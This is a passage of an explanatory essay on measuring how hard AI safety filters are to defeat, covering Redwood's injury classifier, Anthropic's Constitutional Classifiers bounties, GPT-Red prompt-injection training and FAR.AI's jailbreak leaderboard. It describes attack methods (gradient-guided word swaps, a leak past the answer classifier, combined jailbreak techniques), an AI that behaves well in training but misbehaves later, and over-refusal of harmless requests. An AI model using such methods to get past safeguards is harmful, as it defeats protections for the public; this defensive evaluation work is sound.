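In the first and third rounds, a writer could submit a snippet once its score fell below 5%, a much easier target than the final threshold of 0.18%.

The tool in the third round used gradients, like the attacks on image classifiers, but let a person choose the edits. It highlighted the words whose numerical representations had the largest gradients, which were the words most likely to affect the score. When the writer clicked on a word, a second language model suggested plausible replacements, and the tool sorted them by how much each would lower the score. The writer then had to judge whether the text still described an injury.

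In one recorded attack, the starting snippet was about searching a building for a survivor among more than a hundred bodies, and it scored 67%. Swapping words lowered the score to 6.6%. The attacker then added a clause by hand, which raised it to 11%, and further swaps lowered it to 0.2%. The attack took 23 minutes.

### Two nearly identical confusion matrices

The counts below follow from the misses and false positive rates that Ziegler and colleagues published. The baseline classifier had no adversarial training, and the final one had all three rounds.

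| True class | Baseline: blocked | Baseline: passed | Final: blocked | Final: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injurious (2,447) | 2,445 | 2 | 2,445 | 2 |
| Harmless (97,586) | about 24,900 | about 72,700 | about 23,900 | about 73,700 |

Both classifiers had a recall of 99.9% and a precision of only 9%. Their accuracy was about 75% and 76%, well below the 97.6% of a filter that passes everything. The false positive rate rose from 25.5% to 27.8% after the second round, then fell to 24.5%, so it did not improve steadily.

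The matrix does not directly give the failure rate of the whole system, because some prompts lead to injuries more often than others. For those prompts the generator may need many attempts, and each attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each accepted snippet a weight w, equal to 1 divided by the share of continuations of its prompt that the classifier accepts. The failure rate is then

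Σ w (accepted injurious snippets) / Σ w (all accepted snippets).

For example, if the classifier accepts one continuation in five, the snippet counts five times. The estimated failure rate per 100,000 was about 2,400 without a filter, 3.0 with the baseline classifier, and 2.2 with the final classifier. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came before any adversarial training.

### What two misses can show

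Two misses in 2,447 is a miss rate of 0.08%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, has limits that satisfy

P(2 or more misses | lower limit) = 2.5%,

P(2 or fewer misses | upper limit) = 2.5%.

Solving these gives a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.30%. If the true miss rate were at the lower limit, a test of this size would produce 0.24 misses on average; at the upper limit, it would produce 7.2. The limits differ by a factor of 30, so the test could easily have failed to show that adversarial training had halved or doubled the miss rate.

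The researchers would have needed roughly 56,000 injurious snippets per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the 0.08% miss rate, if they tested each classifier on a separate sample. At the natural rate of injuries, finding that many would mean labeling about 2.3 million snippets per classifier.

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for counts this small. Here it would run from −0.03%, which is impossible, to 0.20%, which is too low. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The Wilson interval here is 0.02% to 0.30%, close to the exact one.

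The four classifiers, from the baseline to the final one, missed only four different snippets between them, and the researchers considered only one of these clearly injurious. That snippet mentions a character who has died, and the final classifier caught it. One of the final classifier's two misses was the line "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which might describe someone who was injured or someone who was drunk.

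### The rule of three

Suppose the classifier had missed nothing. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n injurious snippets is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. With no misses in 2,447, the upper limit would be 0.12%, so even a perfect score would be compatible with about one miss in 800. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million injurious snippets without a miss.

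The rule puts the full 5% chance of error on one side. The two-sided exact interval puts 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n, or 0.15%. Its lower limit is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) found when repeated sampling from a language model produced no harmful answers.

Drug safety researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of it in medical journals back to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. The same question applies to how thoroughly people looked for injuries when they labeled the snippets. The final classifier passed about 73,700 snippets that people had labeled harmless. If one in 10,000 of those labels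 was wrong, the classifier missed about nine injuries instead of two.

Both the interval and the rule of three also assume that future inputs come from the same source as the test set. Here, the source was fan fiction continued by one generator. The researchers had accidentally trained it on the alphabetical beginning of their archive, so it had seen a disproportionate number of stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler acknowledged on AXRP that the test might therefore cover only certain kinds of injury. Inputs from a writer trying to fool the classifier differ even more from the test set, and no number of random snippets can bound how often that writer succeeds.

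### Minutes per successful attack

Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured how long their contractors took to find an injurious snippet that scored below the strict threshold. The table gives the average minutes per success, with 95% intervals.

| Attack | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |

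In the main comparison, each contractor used the tool to attack a randomly chosen classifier each day, without knowing which one. Other contractors checked that the snippets were injurious. The researchers divided the total working time by the number of successes, so time spent on failed attempts counted too.

Adversarial training doubled the time per success, while the number of misses on random snippets stayed at two. The results can differ because the random test estimates the average risk, while the timed attack estimates how long someone takes to find a failure when looking for one. On AXRP, Ziegler compared this to an AI system that behaves well in training but intends to misbehave later. Such a system might fail at random, but so rarely that testers never see it, a danger that loosely corresponds to what the random test measures. It might also wait for an unusual situation, which is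 loosely what the timed attack measures.

Doubling the time per success gives limited protection. If successes arrive at random at a steady rate, one every m minutes on average, the chance of at least one within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/m). In half an hour, a writer with the tool would have a 90% chance of beating the baseline and a 68% chance of beating the final classifier. In two hours, the chances would be above 99.9% for the baseline and 99% for the final classifier. Raising the time per success from 13 minutes to a working year would take about thirteen doublings.

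The number of minutes an attack takes also depends on who is attacking. On AXRP, Ziegler said that the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies and that others almost certainly existed. A better measure would use several groups of attackers and report the fastest group's time.

### A man's heart explodes

The contractors' later successes tended to be mild. One researcher rated the severity of ten examples that had fooled the baseline classifier and ten that had fooled the final one, without knowing which were which. Those that fooled the final classifier were less severe on average. The worst of them only implied that someone's father had died earlier, while the worst against the baseline implied that a character had lost his only hand.

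But a member of the research team did much better than the contractors. After about an hour with the tool, the researcher fooled the classifier with a snippet that included the words "His heart exploded, and he died instantly", followed by an odd list of military phrases.

A few weeks after the paper's first results, the team found a similar failure in about 40 minutes, in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. The lead author, Daniel Ziegler, reported the failure in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published under his username, dmz (2022). He wrote that the team's original announcement had been too positive. They had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor eliminated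 the worst failures.

The generator would probably never write either of these sentences by itself, so they are weak evidence of the filter's everyday failure rate. But a filter that passes a sentence in which a man plainly dies has a serious weakness, and the contractors' average of 26 minutes did not measure how bad a failure could be.

### Learning to recognize the attack

The correction also reported that at an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier called more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although people had labeled about two thirds of them injurious. At the strict threshold of 0.2%, it missed very few of the injurious ones. Training had therefore at most nudged these snippets' scores above 0.2%, and many may have been there already, because their writers had only needed to get the scores below 5%.

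A change that small doesn't require any understanding of injuries. According to dmz, the team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing "telltale signs" of their attacks. These signs were easy to find because the contractors repeated their tactics and the tool's replacements left strange phrases such as "mummified rotting bodies".

The training data would have rewarded this shortcut. Among the tool-assisted rewrites, 62% were injurious, compared with 10% of the ordinary snippets. Recognizing a rewrite therefore raises the odds of an injury by a factor of roughly

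(0.62 / 0.38) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 15.

That would raise a snippet's score from 0.05% to about 0.7%, well above the threshold. Chest drains were a similar shortcut for the X-ray classifiers.

To test the suspicion, writers could rework harmless snippets with the same tool. If the final classifier blocked far more of these than the baseline did, it would have learned to detect the tool. The false positive rate of 24.5% does not show whether it has, because the random test set contains no rewrites.

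Later work on chatbots has found the same problem. *AutoRed* (2025) retrained a small open model on machine-written attacks. The model then did much better on held-out attacks from the same source, which the researchers attributed partly to the shared style. *CHASE* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found that adversarially trained models learn superficial signs of harm and refuse more harmless requests.

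### Small models and borderline examples

An obvious objection is that the experiment was a poor test of adversarial training. The classifier was small even for 2022, and it was trained on only about 6,400 human-written attacks. Many of those were borderline, because the contractors were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. Because of a misunderstanding, the labelers of the test attacks could not answer "Unsure", so they often labeled doubtful cases as injuries. The labelers disagreed on 10.2% of the attacks, compared with 0.4% of the random snippets.

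The researchers accepted most of this. They wrote that their weak results did not show that adversarial training fails, because their own choices could explain those results. Ziegler said on AXRP that their definition of injury had been too broad. He would now judge the classifier on a narrow set of clear failures and train it on a wider one, to leave a margin of safety. But the researchers also argued in the paper that a larger model would not change the situation much, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

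Quintin Pope, commenting on dmz's post, gave GPT-3 the snippet about the exploding eyes. It answered wrongly when he asked directly whether the text contained an injury, but correctly when he had it work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that the correct answer was unsurprising, because he and his colleagues had designed the snippet to fool their own classifier. He said the important question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 with the same tools. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed until it reasoned in steps, so the reasoning seemed to help.

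Thomas is right about the test that would settle the question. Borderline examples may explain why the contractors' successes were so mild, but not why the classifier missed the two deaths, which were unambiguous. The model's size might explain those misses. Current models are far more capable, and one would very likely recognize both deaths, but that wouldn't show how long it could withstand an attack designed for it.

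### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that future researchers measure rare failures with adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into several more common ones. If s is a score that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure, and the failure happens at level L_K, then

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

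Suppose one in ten inputs at each level reaches the next. The probability of rising six levels is then one in a million, and a tester can estimate each step from perhaps a thousand inputs. After each step, the program discards the inputs below the new level, copies the rest, and varies the copies at random while keeping them at or above that level.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted this method to language models. They estimated the probability that a particular word or word fragment would be the model's top prediction, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Text is awkward to vary, so they varied the model's internal signals. The best earlier method tended to give estimates that were too high. Theirs were less biased but more scattered. The models had only one to four layers, small enough that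 earlier researchers had found the true probabilities by running each model on about four billion inputs.

Importance sampling already works on larger models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made an unsafe version of a chatbot by altering its internal signals, collected k answers from it, and estimated the original chatbot's probability of a harmful answer as

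(1/k) Σ [ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ] · h(xᵢ).

p and q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give to answer xᵢ, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is a thousand times less likely to come from the original. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original would give only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one. In their tests, the method needed a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number of samples.

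*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second model. It repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the failure.

These methods would have reduced the work of testing the injury filter, but a person or program has to decide which outputs are failures. Angell and colleagues used an automatic judge. Redwood had only human judges, and as Ziegler pointed out on AXRP, a program that could reliably recognize the missed injuries would have made a better filter. People could still do the judging, though, with a twentieth of the samples.

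The estimates also depend on the inputs. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the riskiest requests in a small test to predict the risk across a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. They assumed that the later requests came from the same source and that attackers did not adapt.

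### Retraining against an attacker that also learns

According to dmz, the team should have retrained the classifier far more often. They updated it only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. They also tried to train a language model as the attacker, but this failed, partly because its attacks became too similar.

OpenAI has since made this approach work on a large scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and several defending models together. The attacks were mostly prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as a web page or email to make an AI system disobey its user or developer. The attacker earned a reward for each valid success, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their task. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on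 a narrow class of attacks, as Redwood's had, but adding more defenders made its attacks more varied. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

Wallace and colleagues then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6 and checked that the model had not just memorized the attacks. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some kinds of task out of this training, including all agentic coding, in which the model works on software by itself. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best. When GPT-Red made new attacks in a setting it had not trained on, fewer than 4% succeeded.

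This is much stronger evidence than Redwood had, although Wallace and colleagues still call robustness "far from solved". *ReSI* (2026) goes further by choosing new sources of attacks and new training methods in each round, which should make it harder for a model to rely on recognizing one attacker's style.

GPT-5.6 might still have learned GPT-Red's style, since the same attacker produced both the training attacks and most of the tests. The model also resisted every attack in a collection that people wrote for a 2025 competition, but they were attacking older models and could not adapt to this one. Giving new human attackers access to GPT-5.6 and timing them would be closer to Redwood's measurement.

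## Chatbot safety filters scored by the effort needed to defeat them

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its filters on a much larger scale than Redwood did. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with Claude and block those that would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Testers score such filters by the hours, queries or dollars it takes to defeat them, because a random sample of conversations would contain hardly any real attempts to get this help.

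### A filter trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not help with. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers to fit each rule. The developers then create more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreaks. If a rule changes, they can generate new training data without collecting any by hand.

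The first version had two classifiers, one for the user's question and one for Claude's answer. The answer classifier works while Claude is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If sₜ is the score after token t, the filter stops an answer of T tokens when

max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T) > threshold.

One high score is enough, so a long harmless answer has more chances to set off a false alarm than a short one.

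### Why testers count universal jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting method that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and produces detailed, specific answers. They count these instead of single misses because they are concerned with attackers who lack expert training, who would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. Such an attacker would get little use from a single leaked answer, but a universal jailbreak would in effect give them a chatbot without safeguards.

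Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 questions to complete a project, and a jailbreak works on each question with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 20 answers is q²⁰, which is 36% if q is 95% and 0.004% if q is 60%. Sharma and colleagues use a model of this kind, which they call illustrative, to argue that their filters could make success less likely by several orders of magnitude. The model probably overstates the filters' effect, since a real attacker could retry a question or find some of the answers elsewhere.

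The argument is also weaker for cyberattacks, where one good answer might do damage by itself. This became a practical question in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut both off for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order seemed to rest on a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws. It argued that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

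This is only Anthropic's account, because the order gave no details. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In July, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are, noting that developers and governments had not agreed on one.

### The 2025 bounty

For the first large test, Anthropic and the bug-bounty company HackerOne invited 405 people from 800 applicants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to get Claude to answer ten weapons-related questions that it should refuse, and a jailbreak could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many it got answered.

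Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, based on usage logs calibrated against the participants' own reports. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is therefore a conservative figure. The researchers warn that the estimate may still be too high because it relies on self-reported hours.

To grade the answers, they put each question to a model without safeguards. A language model listed the key facts in the unguarded model's answers, and another counted how many appeared in a participant's answer. The participant's answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. Unlike a real attacker, participants learned which of their answers had passed and, for most of the program, could resubmit once.

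None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When success required the full detail of an unguarded model's answers, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant reached six across all their reports combined.

Only four reports passed on the hardest question, while more than 30 passed on the easiest, so with ten easy questions, someone might well have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues also found that the best reports had mostly exploited the grading method rather than the filters, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

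One report did seem to succeed on everything. Anthropic traced this to a fault in the software around the filter, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged the text. Leaving this report out is fair in a test of the classifier, but a test of the whole service should count it because an attacker would still have received the answers.

The filters did worse in a public challenge in February 2025 than in the earlier, invited bounty, where nobody found a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system, and four teams passed all eight levels. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. The four teams shared $55,000.

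### Harmless requests that the filters refused

The prototype tested in the invited bounty would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that strict is unusable, and its strictness must account for some of its success. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version with many more examples of permitted content. It covered only chemical weapons, and they tested it automatically on held-out jailbreak attempts.

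| Measure | Claude alone | Claude with the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | over 95% |
| Increase in refusals on ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Increase in computing cost | – | 23.7% |

Roughly 250 of the 5,681 attempts in the held-out set still succeeded, but no single method got answers to all ten questions. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to a net increase of about 19 refusals.

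These results are often quoted alongside the bounty, but they come from a different filter. When the researchers used the improved method for all four kinds of weapon, the filter refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. It also blocked more of a sample of the bounty's attacks than the prototype had, but the participants had designed those attacks against the prototype, so the test was not adaptive.

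An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most often. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would run into the filter more often than a typical user.

### Reading the question and answer together

In further tests, Anthropic found attacks that succeeded because the first version judged questions and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It needed about 50% more computing than the earlier filters.

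A two-stage version of the filter reduces the computation needed. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes about one in ten to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block it. If the larger check takes 1 unit of computation and the smaller takes a third of a unit, the average per exchange is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units.

The saving comes with a risk, because the filter blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. If R₁ is the recall of the first stage and R₂ is the recall of the second stage on the harmful exchanges that reach it, then

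R = R₁ × R₂.

If the first stage of a two-stage filter flags 98% of harmful inputs and the second flags 95% of those, overall recall is 93.1%. An attacker needs to fool only one stage, so developers have to set the first stage's threshold low enough to pass nearly everything harmful to the second.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the filter then combined the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

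### Thirteen failures against two

Anthropic ran a bounty on each version, this time with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a high-risk vulnerability, listed in the table as a serious failure, when an attack gets answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The rates and costs are theirs, and the intervals are calculated from their counts.

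| Filter | Attack queries | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

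The intervals are calculated like the exact one for Redwood's two misses, but with the Poisson distribution, which suits rare events in a very large number of tries. For 13 failures, the limits are 6.9 and 22.2, and dividing by 695 thousand queries gives 0.010 and 0.032 failures per thousand queries. For two failures, the limits are 0.24 and 7.2, which gives 0.001 and 0.032. The exchange classifier's interval contains the interval for the separate classifiers, except for a part at the top too small to show after rounding. The counts alone are therefore not enough to tell which filter is stronger.

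Two intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference, so a direct comparison of the counts is useful. If both filters failed at the same rate per query, each of the 15 failures would have a 24.5% chance (226 / 921) of coming from the exchange classifier. That classifier would then have two or fewer failures about 25% of the time, so luck could easily explain the gap.

The three newer versions all read the question and answer together, and they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries combined. If their true failure rate were the same as that of the separate classifiers, they would do at least this well only about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the new approach works better, provided the bounties were comparable.

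However, the filters protected different Claude models. Before testing the two-stage version, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading guides, raised the top reward to $35,000 and stopped charging queries against a limited credit. Better guidance and rewards should lead to more failures per query. Free queries could lower that rate, because participants can waste more of them.

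### Queries, hours and the people who gave up

Participants sent the final version about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. At that pace, a query is usually a small step in developing an attack rather than a complete attempt. A participant who sends twice as many trivial variations halves the failure rate per query without making the filter any stronger.

Hours are easier to interpret, but the published discovery times cover only people who succeeded. Against the separate classifiers, four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One jailbreak did the same against the exchange classifier and took 100 hours to find. The five serious failures of the two-stage version took an average of 33 hours to find, and none produced answers to every question at the required level of detail. The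 final version's single serious failure took 30 hours to find.

If failed attempts count too, as in Redwood's timings, finding a serious failure of the final version took 1,736 hours. That figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether an attack is worth trying, while 30 hours better indicates what a talented attacker might need. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak of the final version, but by the rule of three, that result is still compatible with similar participants finding one every 580 hours.

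The final version flagged 0.05% of ordinary requests during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but that earlier figure was for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own rebuilt version of the separate classifiers, and the final version's rate is about a third lower than that. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

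Anthropic describes the 0.05% figure as refusals of harmless queries, but it includes any real attacks the filter caught. Most of the flags are probably still false alarms. If one request in 100,000 were a real attack and the filter caught them all, only 2% of its flags would be correct.

### Experts outside the bounty

Bounty participants made 569,000 queries to the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents this version as ready for production and reports that no attack got all eight answers in the required detail, but it does not mention the experts' results.

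As in Redwood's experiment, the score depends on the testers as much as on the filter. People in a bounty program risk working for weeks without pay, and they may stop once an attack is good enough to earn the reward. Professional testers can bring tools and experience from earlier jobs, as a well-funded attacker could. Research in 2025 found that many published defenses for text models can be defeated by attackers who adapt to them. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a separate result for expert testers on the final version, so its clean record may be partly due to who attacked it.

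*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found jailbreaks for every system it tested, but that they are becoming harder to develop. For some models, the time needed to develop one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models, and Davies credits the progress to deliberate work on safeguards.

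Independent experts may also find jailbreaks that never reach the developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

Bounties run by different companies are hard to compare, because each company chooses its own questions, rewards and testers. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that Gleave leads, instead ran the same attacks on four companies' chatbots. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from late June and July 2026.

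Timm and colleagues started from 67 known techniques and put together 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced tester chose another 500. The target requests covered five domains, with 72 in each. To save money, they first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain, then on 24, and dropped it from a domain if it failed on more than half. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full 72 requests in any domain.

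| Chatbot | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The average cost is the total spent on random combinations divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first success:

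cost = c × (8 + 95s) × n × d.

Here c is the price of one attempt, and s is the share of combinations that pass a quick test on 8 requests. Those that pass get 95 more attempts, for a total of 103, which is enough to tell a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. n is the average number of combinations per success. d is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and larger if many are near-copies, because near-copies are harder to find by random search.

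Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of combinations pass the quick test, one in 50 is universal and d is 1.5. The cost is then 0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $66.

By this method, Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 to defeat, depending on the domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581. Neither had a universal jailbreak in biology. The estimates depend heavily on the method. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, apparently using the simple average, while the estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success is $206. The chatbots ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

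### What the $14,200 covers

The figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that would work is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. This sets a minimum for the average cost, but a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were $14,200, an attacker who spent a tenth of that would have about a 10% chance of success.

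The same $14,200 applies to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, although an attempt presumably costs a different amount on each chatbot. The figure is best read as a rough minimum and cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust.

The more serious limit is that the test used only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the chatbot's responses. They say such attacks can work especially well against the most robust systems but cost too much to run at this scale. They describe their standard as a minimum, so failing it shows a weakness, but passing it does not show that a chatbot is secure. The dollar figures also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

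In a human-labeled sample, the automatic grader missed 23.6% of true successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates applied to every attack, a combination would have to succeed about 98% of the time to score 75%. In biology, where the grader missed a third of true successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average.

The grader must do better than this on the strongest attacks, since hundreds of them reached 75% in other domains. Still, the grader may partly explain the lack of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. Real protection probably explains more of it, because both services blocked at least 80% of plainly worded biology requests before the model started to answer.

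Timm and colleagues say the grader's errors do not affect the comparison between chatbots, citing similar miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and an earlier version of Grok. The labeled sample contained no true successes against Claude or GPT models, so the grader's miss rate for those models is unknown.

The leaderboard also doesn't measure wrongly refused requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would tie for first place. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all the harmful requests when FAR.AI sent them without a jailbreak, but Anthropic acknowledges that many users have complained that its safeguards are too broad. Sending each chatbot a matching set of legitimate questions about chemistry, biology and computer security would show how much of its robustness comes from refusing too much.
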